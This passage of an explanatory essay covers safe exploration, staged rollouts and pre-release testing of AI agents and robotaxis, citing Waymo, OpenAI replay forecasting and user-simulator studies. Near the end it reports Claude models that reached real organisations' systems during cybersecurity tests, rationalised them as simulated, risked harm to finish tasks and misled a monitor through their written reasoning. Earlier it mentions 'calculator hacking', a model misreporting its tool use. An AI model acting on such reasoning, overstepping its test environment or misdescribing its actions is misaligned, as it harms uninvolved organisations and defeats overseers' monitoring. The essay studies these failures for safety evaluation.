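The last assumption is that harm ends with the episode. In SOOPER's experiments, someone could put the race car back at the start before each run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that drones can usually be reset this way, at least during training, but that a batch chemical reactor often can't be once irreversible reactions have begun. Some of an agent's mistakes can be undone, as when a programmer restores an earlier version of a file from a repository, but a sent email or a leaked password can't be taken back. Some harm also appears long after the session, such as a fault that another company copies into its own product. An algorithm that resets its cost count to zero for each session would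 not count that harm.

Wendl and colleagues describe learning without resets as an open challenge for their approach. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to do well in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking a mentor for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the mentor is competent and that the agent can apply a lesson from one situation to similar ones.

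### Products that come close

Small physical systems fit the theory best. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes tuning the controller of a four-rotor drone with a modified SafeOpt. The engineers had safe initial settings, a measure of how well the drone flew and a minimum acceptable performance. They didn't specify a slope bound, so the safety guarantee depended on the accuracy of the statistical model's uncertainty ranges, but a failure would probably have destroyed only the drone. A robot in a fenced-off area of a factory is similar, provided that it can stop without dropping something dangerous.

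Some software also comes fairly close to meeting the assumptions. For Cursor's Tab, showing nothing is a safe fallback. An unwanted suggestion does little harm and is revealed at once when the programmer rejects it, although neither is true of a bug that the programmer accepts. A coding agent that works on a separate copy of a project can also satisfy several of the assumptions, because its developer can throw the copy away after a mistake and harm can't spread until someone puts the changes into use. The theory covers the agent's work on the copy but not the decision to accept that work.

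It is harder to say whether a robotaxi in a mapped service area fits the theory's assumptions. Its company can measure crashes and hard braking, and can begin on slow roads. But a small change, such as a child stepping off a curb, can make a safe speed deadly, and nobody can undo a fatal crash. Driver assistance that works on almost any road fits the assumptions less well, because its fallback is a driver who may not be paying attention.

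General agents with access to email, payments or live databases are furthest from meeting these assumptions. Nobody can list all the harms they might cause or say how sharply safety falls from one task to the next, and they can do permanent harm in a single step. A developer that releases such an agent into hospital software and calls this safe exploration should be able to name the limit on harm, the safe fallback and the evidence that connects hospital work to tasks it has already tested.

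## Staged rollouts and what each stage can show

A developer that can't certify a new use in advance can still open it to a few people first. In a *staged rollout*, the developer chooses a group, decides which results would stop the trial, monitors a set amount of use, and then either enlarges the group or returns to the earlier version. For the coding agent, the first group might be three hospitals that keep daily backups. The developer might stop the trial if any patient record is permanently lost, or if more than one session in 200 causes damage that has to be repaired from a backup. After 5,000 sessions within those limits, the developer would admit 30 hospitals.

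*Statement 35* of an Australian government standard for AI systems requires agencies to deploy in phases. They can split traffic between the old and new versions, or start with a subset of users, to detect problems before full deployment. The requirement doesn't set a group size or a stopping rule, although these largely determine what a trial can show.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose each use causes a certain harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses include at least one harm is

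1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Its last column gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a trial with no observed harm, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

| Uses | Chance of seeing the harm | Average number of harms | Upper bound after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 percent | 0.1 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | 1 | 1 in 3,300 |
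| 30,000 | 95 percent | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 percent | 10 | 1 in 33,000 |

If a trial of n uses produces no harm, the upper bound on p, the chance of harm per use, is the value at which a clean trial would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A developer with 1,000 clean uses therefore can't rule out harm in one use in 333. If it then opens the agent to a million uses, it can't rule out 3,000 harms.

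If a harm occurs with probability p per use, the developer needs about 3/p uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Those uses cause about three harms on average, however rare the harm is. That may be acceptable if each harm is a corrupted spreadsheet, but not if each is a death.

A stopping rule reduces the number of harms in a trial if each harm is visible at once. A developer that stops at the first harm will cause 0.95 harms on average in a trial of up to 30,000 uses, rather than three. But if hospitals take a week to report a lost record and the trial has 2,000 uses a day, the agent may complete another 14,000 uses before the developer learns of the loss, causing as many as 1.4 more harms on average.

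The bound also helps a developer decide how quickly to expand a rollout. If a trial finds no harms, the next stage could still cause up to three on average if it is the same size, or up to 30 if it is ten times as large.

### Learning from near misses

A developer can sometimes learn about a harm before it occurs by watching for *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, a permission check might block a coding agent's attempt to delete a live database. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses and there are 100 near misses for every harm. A near miss then occurs once in 100 uses, so 300 uses have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one, while causing only 0.03 harms on average.

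To estimate the rate of harm, the developer multiplies the rate of near misses by the share that would turn into harm. That share can change in new conditions. On hobby projects, perhaps one attempted deletion in 1,000 destroys anything permanently, because programmers keep copies. In a hospital with poor backups, the share might be one in ten. The agent could then do 100 times as much harm even if it attempted deletions at the same rate.

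The developer also has to act on the warnings. Tesla recorded George McGee's repeated misuse of Autopilot but did little to restrict it before his fatal crash.

Training can make near misses less informative. If a developer trains the agent on the near misses it has recorded, those events will become rarer, while faults that leave no record may stay as common as before. Estimates based on the old ratio of 100 to one would then make the agent look safer than it is. Some harms also have no near misses to count. A security hole, for example, may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

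### What a clean trial can miss

A trial also shows only what the developer measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, passed its A/B test because users seemed to like it. The formula can give misleading results even when the developer measures the right thing.

Some harms appear late. Suppose a security hole takes three months to come to light and the agent's total use doubles every month. Only one-eighth of all uses are then more than three months old, and only those can count as clean. After 80,000 uses with no known hole, 10,000 count, so the upper bound on the rate of holes is 3/10,000 rather than 3/80,000. Faster growth doesn't help much, because each new use still needs three months before it can count.

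An attacker who finds a way to hijack an agent may also wait to use it. They have little reason to target 1,000 testers if the agent will soon have a million customers, and an early attack would give the developer a chance to fix the weakness. The probability of harm per use can therefore rise with the number of users, which the formula doesn't account for. Paid attackers can find some of these weaknesses, but they may miss ones that a criminal would find.

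Early users often differ from later ones. Suppose the volunteers in a trial are expert programmers who catch most mistakes, so the agent does harm once in 100,000 uses. With ordinary staff, it does harm once in 5,000. A trial of 30,000 uses by the experts has a 74 percent chance of showing no harm, but the next 30,000 uses by ordinary staff will cause harm six times on average.

Developers can also fool themselves by looking at the data repeatedly. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is a 37 percent chance that a trial of 10,000 uses will end without the harm appearing. A developer that makes an ineffective fix after each failed trial and tries again has a 90 percent chance of getting a clean trial within five attempts. If it looks only at the last trial, it will conclude that the fix worked. To avoid this, the developer can set the number of trials in advance, or count the earlier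 failures unless separate tests show that the fix solved the problem.

When a fix does change the system, the earlier clean uses are direct evidence only about the older version. Suppose an agent has 10,000 uses a day and the developer updates it every week. No version gets more than 70,000 uses, so even a perfect record can't bring the upper bound on its failure rate below about 1 in 23,000. The developer can carry over evidence from older versions only if it has reason to believe the update changed nothing relevant. *Statement 35* includes the effects of automatic model updates, and ways to disable them, among the things agencies typically check before deployment.

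### A speed limit on growth

A developer gains from expansion but doesn't bear all the harm, so it has a reason to move to the next stage too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator should respond when the company may know more than the regulator. In their model, the company chooses the scale of a technology in each period and learns both by doing and by waiting. It can increase the scale but never reduce it. Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible, because the developer can't retrieve downloaded copies.

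The technology is either beneficial or harmful. Let v be society's payoff, which is zero if nobody uses the technology. It rises with scale if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful. The company's payoff is

u = g(v), where g(0) = 0

The function g is increasing and convex, so its slope never decreases as v rises. The company may therefore count losses less than gains, but it never profits when society loses. For example, a company might receive all of the benefit and pay for 30 percent of the harm.

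An *adaptive speed limit* sets the maximum scale at which a company may deploy a technology in each period. The company pays no tax below the limit. The regulator sets each limit at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology, using only the evidence it has by then.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other combination of taxes and limits in their model gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The worst case covers every way the company might learn and every payoff of the form g(v). If the company knows nothing extra, no rule can give society more than the regulator's own plan would, so no rule can guarantee more than that. If the company knows more, it can depart from the plan only by going slower, and they show that it will do so only when that is at least as good for society as following the plan.

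As a simplified example, suppose each unit of scale brings society $1 if the technology is beneficial and costs it $3 if it is harmful. Society should expand only if the chance of a benefit is above 75 percent, but a company that pays for 30 percent of the harm will want to expand above 47 percent. If the company privately learns that the chance is 40 percent, it stops short of the limit, and society avoids an expected loss. If it learns that the chance is 60 percent, it expands even though society expects to lose, and the limit reduces the size of that mistake without preventing it.

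In a second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider whether a regulator would keep to its policy as events unfold. If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. They also note that slower growth can leave time to reduce the harm itself, for instance through safety research or new laws.

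### A company that profits from failure

A company that values data may not fit these assumptions. In the invented hospital example, the developer gained $50 per 1,000 uses while society lost $650. No increasing function g with g(0) = 0 allows this, because a negative payoff for society, v, can't produce a positive payoff for the developer, u. The proof depends on the company responding to bad news, but evidence of harm might not slow such a company down.

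The speed limit still works even if the company always expands as far as the limit allows. The company then follows the regulator's planned path, and society gets the expected payoff of that plan. Society loses the benefit of the caution that a company with less interest in the data might have shown by slowing down when it privately discovered a problem. But society does no worse than if the regulator had run the technology itself.

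A company could do more damage if it wanted to expand most when the technology was failing. Suppose the regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the technology is beneficial, and permits one unit. If the company uses the full unit either way, the expected value is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. But suppose the company secretly knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the company uses the full unit to collect examples of failure, and if it is beneficial, the company uses only half. The expected value falls to 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $3 = −$0.20. However, a real developer would seldom hold back a product that works, because it would lose customers, so it seems more likely to expand to the limit in both cases.

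A more practical difficulty is deciding what to limit. The model represents scale as a single number, but a developer can increase the risk without adding users, for example by connecting its agent to hospital databases. A useful limit would have to apply to exposure, including the severity of the possible harm. The regulator also needs evidence to adjust the limit, and that evidence is usually in logs the developer holds. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature.

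### Waymo's stages

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands by city, type of road and group of riders. Its process includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo says it drives with a specialist on board, then carries employees with nobody behind the wheel, then admits people from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston and Dallas, the interest-list stage ran from February to August 2026, with more than 100,000 riders in one city and nearly 150,000 in the other. In September, Waymo let 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville ride on accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's, after a launch in Phoenix and early access for selected Nashville teenagers.

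Waymo learns more about later driving from its early riders than an AI agent's developer learns about later tasks from early users. A passenger chooses the destination but doesn't drive, so an employee and a tourist on the same street expose the car to much the same hazards. A new user of a coding agent, however, can give it a kind of task that earlier users didn't.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared a broader set of crashes, those that people would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had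 68 percent fewer of these per mile in four cities. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 15 percent chance of having none. The upper bound on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious-injury crash lower the bound to about 0.045, well below the human rate there of 0.15. The case for Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore depends partly on how closely the city's streets resemble those of other cities.

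Waymo's overall average also combines different results for different types of crash. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and the human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 95 percent figure can't show that Waymo was ready to drive in snow or on freeways.

### What happened on the freeways

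Waymo treated freeways as a separate stage. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported in January that only employees could ride on the city's freeways at first. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to some paying riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, after more than a year of testing with employees and their guests.

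Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cited millions of freeway miles, comprehensive testing and preparation with safety officials as evidence of readiness. But miles are a poor measure of experience with rare situations. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025) reports a Waymo engineer's observation that critical events happen less often on freeways, which leaves fewer chances to show how the system handles them. Waymo also used closed courses and simulation for this reason. If a car met a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, 3 million miles would include only 300 closures. Even if the cars handled all 300 correctly, their true failure rate at closures could still be one in 100.

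In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones". Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a recall report saying its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo updated the software and returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

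Then it happened again. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On November 6, the company released an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. According to the recall notice that Wilkins quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days later. Rivers gives the date as November 9. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident with three cars near Burlingame to November 5. If this was the same incident, it happened before the update and doesn't show that the update failed.)

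Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed lanes and once over their failure to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. A software update had already fixed the hand-signal problem, but by the end of November Waymo's only fix for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

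The eleven near misses in October and November gave Waymo and the DMV a reason to act before anyone was hurt. None caused a collision, but eleven incidents are too few to show that entering a closed lane is usually harmless. They are compatible with a collision rate as high as 24 percent, and the true figure could be higher because three of the cars were at the same closure.

The incidents also suggest how long Waymo should wait before trusting a fix. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so even if an update changed nothing, there would be about a 50 percent chance of three days without an incident. Waymo would need about two weeks without an incident, at the same level of freeway driving, for good evidence that the rate had fallen, and longer if incidents tend to cluster.

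The stages limited the damage. Waymo could withdraw from freeways within days and keep serving city streets. According to Potter, it also continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But after more than a year of tests with employees, a recall and two updates, the cars were still driving into closed lanes that road workers might have been using.

Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments". The company evidently expects to keep learning from public driving after a stage begins, but this doesn't show that it opened freeways to collect data. Its announcement stressed faster trips and access to airports, which would be sufficient reasons to open them.

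### Stages for a browser agent

Anthropic also released its browser agent in stages. After a small first stage that excluded some risky uses, it expanded access by subscription plan, which is a poor guide to the work people do. A Max subscriber may be a lawyer with confidential email, and a customer on a cheaper plan may only want to book a restaurant. Waymo's division between streets and freeways matches a difference in risk much more closely.

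Anthropic's main safety figures for the agent were the success rates of simulated attacks. The company can run thousands of these without harming a customer, so it can learn about risks with much less customer exposure than if it waited for real attacks. But even if a test included 1,000 independent attacks and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, and that limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test. The November 2025 model did much worse against stronger attacks.

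### Who decides on the next stage

Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is ready. It says it applies its own approval guidelines to each release candidate and presents the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It then uses crash data from the road to check whether this process works. The freeway data was unfavorable, and in California the DMV took over the decision. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo must now show that its cars are safe enough to return, whereas before the order it could continue until the DMV found a reason to intervene.

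The DMV could do this because Waymo needs a state permit. Anthropic itself chose the groups for its browser agent, decided which test results were good enough and expanded access at each stage. A company in this position gains customers, and often training data, when it judges that a stage has succeeded. If it published the stopping rule and the required number of clean uses before each stage began, outsiders could at least check whether it had kept to them.

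## Collecting data without exposing people

Even a small first stage of a rollout exposes some people to a system's failures. A developer can learn some of the same things without that stage by having the system make predictions without acting on them, rerunning it on past cases, simulating users, testing it in a replica of the place where it operates, or paying people to take the risk.

### Shadow mode

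In shadow mode, which Tesla has used for its driving software, a person does the job while the system only records what it would have done. For example, a coding agent could read each request to change a hospital's scheduling software and write a version that nobody installs. The developer would then compare it with the version an engineer wrote. The agent's mistakes can't hurt patients this way, but if the developer stores patients' records, they could still leak, as ChatGPT users' images did.

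Shadow mode saves reviewers time because they can focus on disagreements. Suppose the agent and the engineer each make 10,000 decisions and disagree on 200. If reviewers find that the engineer was right on 150 of these, the agent made at least 150 mistakes. It may have made many more, because both could have been wrong on some of the 9,800 decisions where they agreed.

The recording doesn't show how the world would have responded to the system's own action. If a car's software would have braked but the human driver kept going, the recording shows only what the driver behind did when the car ahead didn't brake. This is the overlap problem again, since the log contains no example of the system's action. Shadow mode also hides compounding errors. If an agent's second step would have corrupted a database, the agent still starts its third step with an intact one, because the engineer made the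 real change. It could agree with the engineer on almost every step and still do badly when working alone.

Simulation can partly show how other drivers would respond to driving software. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes replacing one human driver in recorded traffic with the software. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements as long as the software drives much as the human did. If the difference passes a threshold, simulated drivers that can react take control of the other vehicles. From that point, the accuracy of the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

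Waymo met the same problem when it simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over from the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that such simulations can't establish the outcome exactly. In some simulated collisions, the other driver might have reacted differently and avoided the crash. In some simulated near misses, the other driver might have been distracted and crashed. The paper suggests assigning probabilities to the possible reactions. If the other driver would brake in time in 90 percent of cases, the event would count as a tenth of a collision. But Waymo would still need a good estimate of that probability, and the best evidence about how people react to an automated car comes from letting the car drive.

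### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also test a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes cutting off a recent conversation after one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply, which the user never sees. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools, and a separate audit looks for kinds not on the list. OpenAI uses the share of replies with each kind of misbehavior as its forecast of how common that kind will be after release. Once the model is public, the company applies the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

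In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had changed the method after the model's release. Across the releases they made forecasts for, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a fault was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

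The researchers also compared the replay method with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for the existing test.

The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults than assuming that each would stay as common as before, but it was no better on average. Among the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. A warning is most useful for faults that change this much, but a developer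 doesn't know beforehand which ones will.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more reliable. They also found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one, fairly common fault.

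Replay is a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays.

For a developer considering a new use, the larger limitation is that replay depends on old requests. It suits a new version of an existing product, but if nobody has used the coding agent on hospital software, there are no hospital sessions to replay. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a large change in a model's capabilities. The method also replays only one reply, so the user never reacts to it.

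Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent needs its tools to respond. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, starting from about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of outside services. OpenAI tested the simulations by having a model pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulator lacked these aids.

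The original session is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path. That is also when the developer has most reason to worry about what the model will do.

Replay gives developers a legitimate safety reason to keep conversations and an advantage over outside auditors. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Auditors could therefore roughly check ordinary chatbot behavior without the company's logs.

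### Simulated users and streets

Simulated users put no customer at risk, but they can make an agent look better than it is. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with 451 people, the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and 77.8 percent with the most lenient simulator. A developer using that simulator would have seen about two-fifths fewer failures (22.2 percent of tasks instead of 36.4 percent).

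Some differences between people's behavior and the simulators' were large. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. People were polite in 15 percent of their messages, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. In a small test, instructions based on these findings moved some of a simulator's behaviors closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

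The success rates are also imperfect, because they come from an automatic check of whether the final database matched the expected result. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap of 14 percentage points therefore measures a difference in test scores, and the gap in customer satisfaction could be larger or smaller.

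Newer simulators can be hard to tell from real users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people looked at pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with a real user. They chose the simulated user 46 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

But a simulated user can sound real and still give bad feedback. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favor one agent over others. Four existing methods for checking simulators detected at most six of the ten, and none detected the favoritism. Some overall scores were even higher for simulators that accepted broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had also chosen the faults. None of the six simulators they compared with it was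 best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, resembling users as a group, and staying faithful to an individual user.

*ARGUS* (2026) looked at successful conversations between agents and standard user simulators. In 48 to 61 percent of them, the simulated user broke its rules. Some gave away important information too early, and others gave in when the agent struggled. A stricter simulator reduced the share to about 34 percent. The paper warns that an agent trained with such simulated users could learn to exploit their weaknesses instead of improving at the task, which would be another form of reward hacking.

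Developers can use recordings of real people to improve simulators, with mixed results so far. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), the best simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to a real user's next reply but only 44.9 over three consecutive replies. Some simulators also asked for extra checks that the real user had not requested. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) adjusted simulators to match real users, then compared the agent's success rates with simulated users to the 61 percent it achieved with people. The adjustment helped when the simulator was based on GPT or Gemini, but with Llama the unadjusted version came closest to the 61 percent. Even when the adjustment works, it requires data from real people, so simulation reduces the need for live data but doesn't remove it.

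Driving simulations also reproduce real failures imperfectly. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports hundreds of tests that used the same road layouts and obstacles in full simulation, in two setups that added physical equipment, and in the real world. Mixed reality, one of the partly physical setups, reproduced real failures better than full simulation or the other partly physical setup. Developers can therefore learn more by adding real equipment to a simulation while keeping the obstacles virtual.

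### Practicing in copies

A developer can also copy the place where a real user's task begins and let the agent practice there. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, from November 2026, describes a method that does this after a single live attempt:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment before the task starts.
2. The agent does the task once for the user, who gives a score and a comment.
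3. When the computer is free, the system restores the snapshot in seven isolated copies, and the agent attempts the task again in each.
4. A fixed copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores the seven new attempts.
5. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.

The training compares each attempt with the average of its group:

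Aₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rₖ is the score of attempt k, r̄ is the average of the seven scores, σ is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update works much like the one for Cursor's Tab, with Aₖ in place of the reward. The models tended to score these attempts too high. If every score is too high by the same amount, Aₖ doesn't change, because rₖ and r̄ rise equally.

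Errors that differ between attempts can still mislead the training. The paper proves that choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts beats making a single attempt, on average, if the best attempt's average advantage over a single one is more than twice the largest scoring error. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the best of seven attempts is on average 0.3 better than a single one. If scores are wrong by at most 0.1, choosing by score gains at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. If they can be wrong by 0.2, a gain is no longer guaranteed, because twice the error is 0.4, which is more than 0.3.

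The researchers tested the method on Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model. On AI research tasks the model had not practiced, the method raised its average score from 21.3 to 41.2. A standard method that learned only from the live attempts, without any copies, raised it to 37.0, about four-fifths of that improvement. On office tasks, the score rose from 40.2 to 46.8 with the copies and to 44.5 with the standard method. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

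The stronger argument for the copies is that the agent needed less live use. After 500 live research tasks, it came close to the level the standard method reached after 1,800. In a short test, the method with copies improved on the original model even when 80 percent of the feedback was misleading, because the criteria still drew on the task and the work.

However, the "user" in these experiments was another model with a hidden list of criteria, and the researchers leave tests with real people at work to future research. When designing the tasks, they also removed skills that needed network access. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that send email or change other companies' systems, which are much harder to copy than a folder of files.

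A coding agent working in a copy of a hospital's scheduling software could delete every appointment without affecting a patient. The developer would learn that the agent makes this mistake, but not whether nurses would misread a screen the agent designed. If the copy contained the same patient records as the original, it would need the same protection. Running the agent on the live software would still expose the hospital to the agent's mistakes.

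### Paid testers and the crash in Tempe

Paid testers can consent to risks that customers may not know about. They also react more realistically than simulators do. Zhou and colleagues, who compared simulators with 451 people, suggest that researchers use simulators to compare agents widely and then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the testers use mock accounts, a mistake affects nobody else, but a tester on a public road can't consent on behalf of the other people there.

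On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was active. A trained operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

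The operator was looking toward the center console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that she looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, or about 57 feet per second. Herzberg died, and the operator was unhurt.

The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

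The operator was what safe exploration theory calls a safe baseline policy, but only while she was paying attention. People find it hard to keep watching a system that mostly works, as the NTSB had already noted in its Autopilot investigation. Training and pay don't remove that difficulty, so a developer that relies on supervisors also has to check that they are watching.

Uber could have kept bystanders out of its tests by using a closed course. But Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that the car's software wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers, and engineers who leave jaywalkers out of the software may leave them out of the test plan too. Closed-course testing protects the public, but it covers only the hazards engineers have thought of, so it can miss others that the car would meet on a public street.

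### When isolation fails

Simulations and copies protect outsiders only if the system can't reach the real world from inside the test. In 2026, Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company was measuring what the models could do, so it ran them without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six that had affected three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by then, and neither had noticed the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. The organizations had no part in the tests and, like Herzberg, had not agreed to any risk.

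In its September assessment, Anthropic traced the incidents to a configuration error in test environments built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

It also found fault with the models. In July, Anthropic had accepted their statements that they believed the real systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward this explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete their task. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, one model, Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

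Anthropic's main practical lesson was that it had relied too heavily on one layer of protection. It now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not access, and monitor each run so that they can stop it in time, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If each of three layers fails in 1 percent of runs and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same run only once in a million runs.

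But layers can fail for the same reason. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

The incidents also revealed a weakness in simulated tests. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehavior this serious. When the company later recreated one of the tests in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, and a newer model, Opus 5, did so in 31 percent. But Opus 5 did so only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show how often it would do the same to a real company.

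Models may be less likely to recognize replayed conversations as tests. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones, while it recognized nearly all traditional tests. An agent's surroundings are harder to simulate this convincingly. Connecting the agent to real services would help, but then a failure of isolation could harm outsiders.

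### What each design leaves to live use

The table assumes that isolation works. If isolation fails, a replay with tools, a simulation or a copy can also expose people and organizations outside the test.

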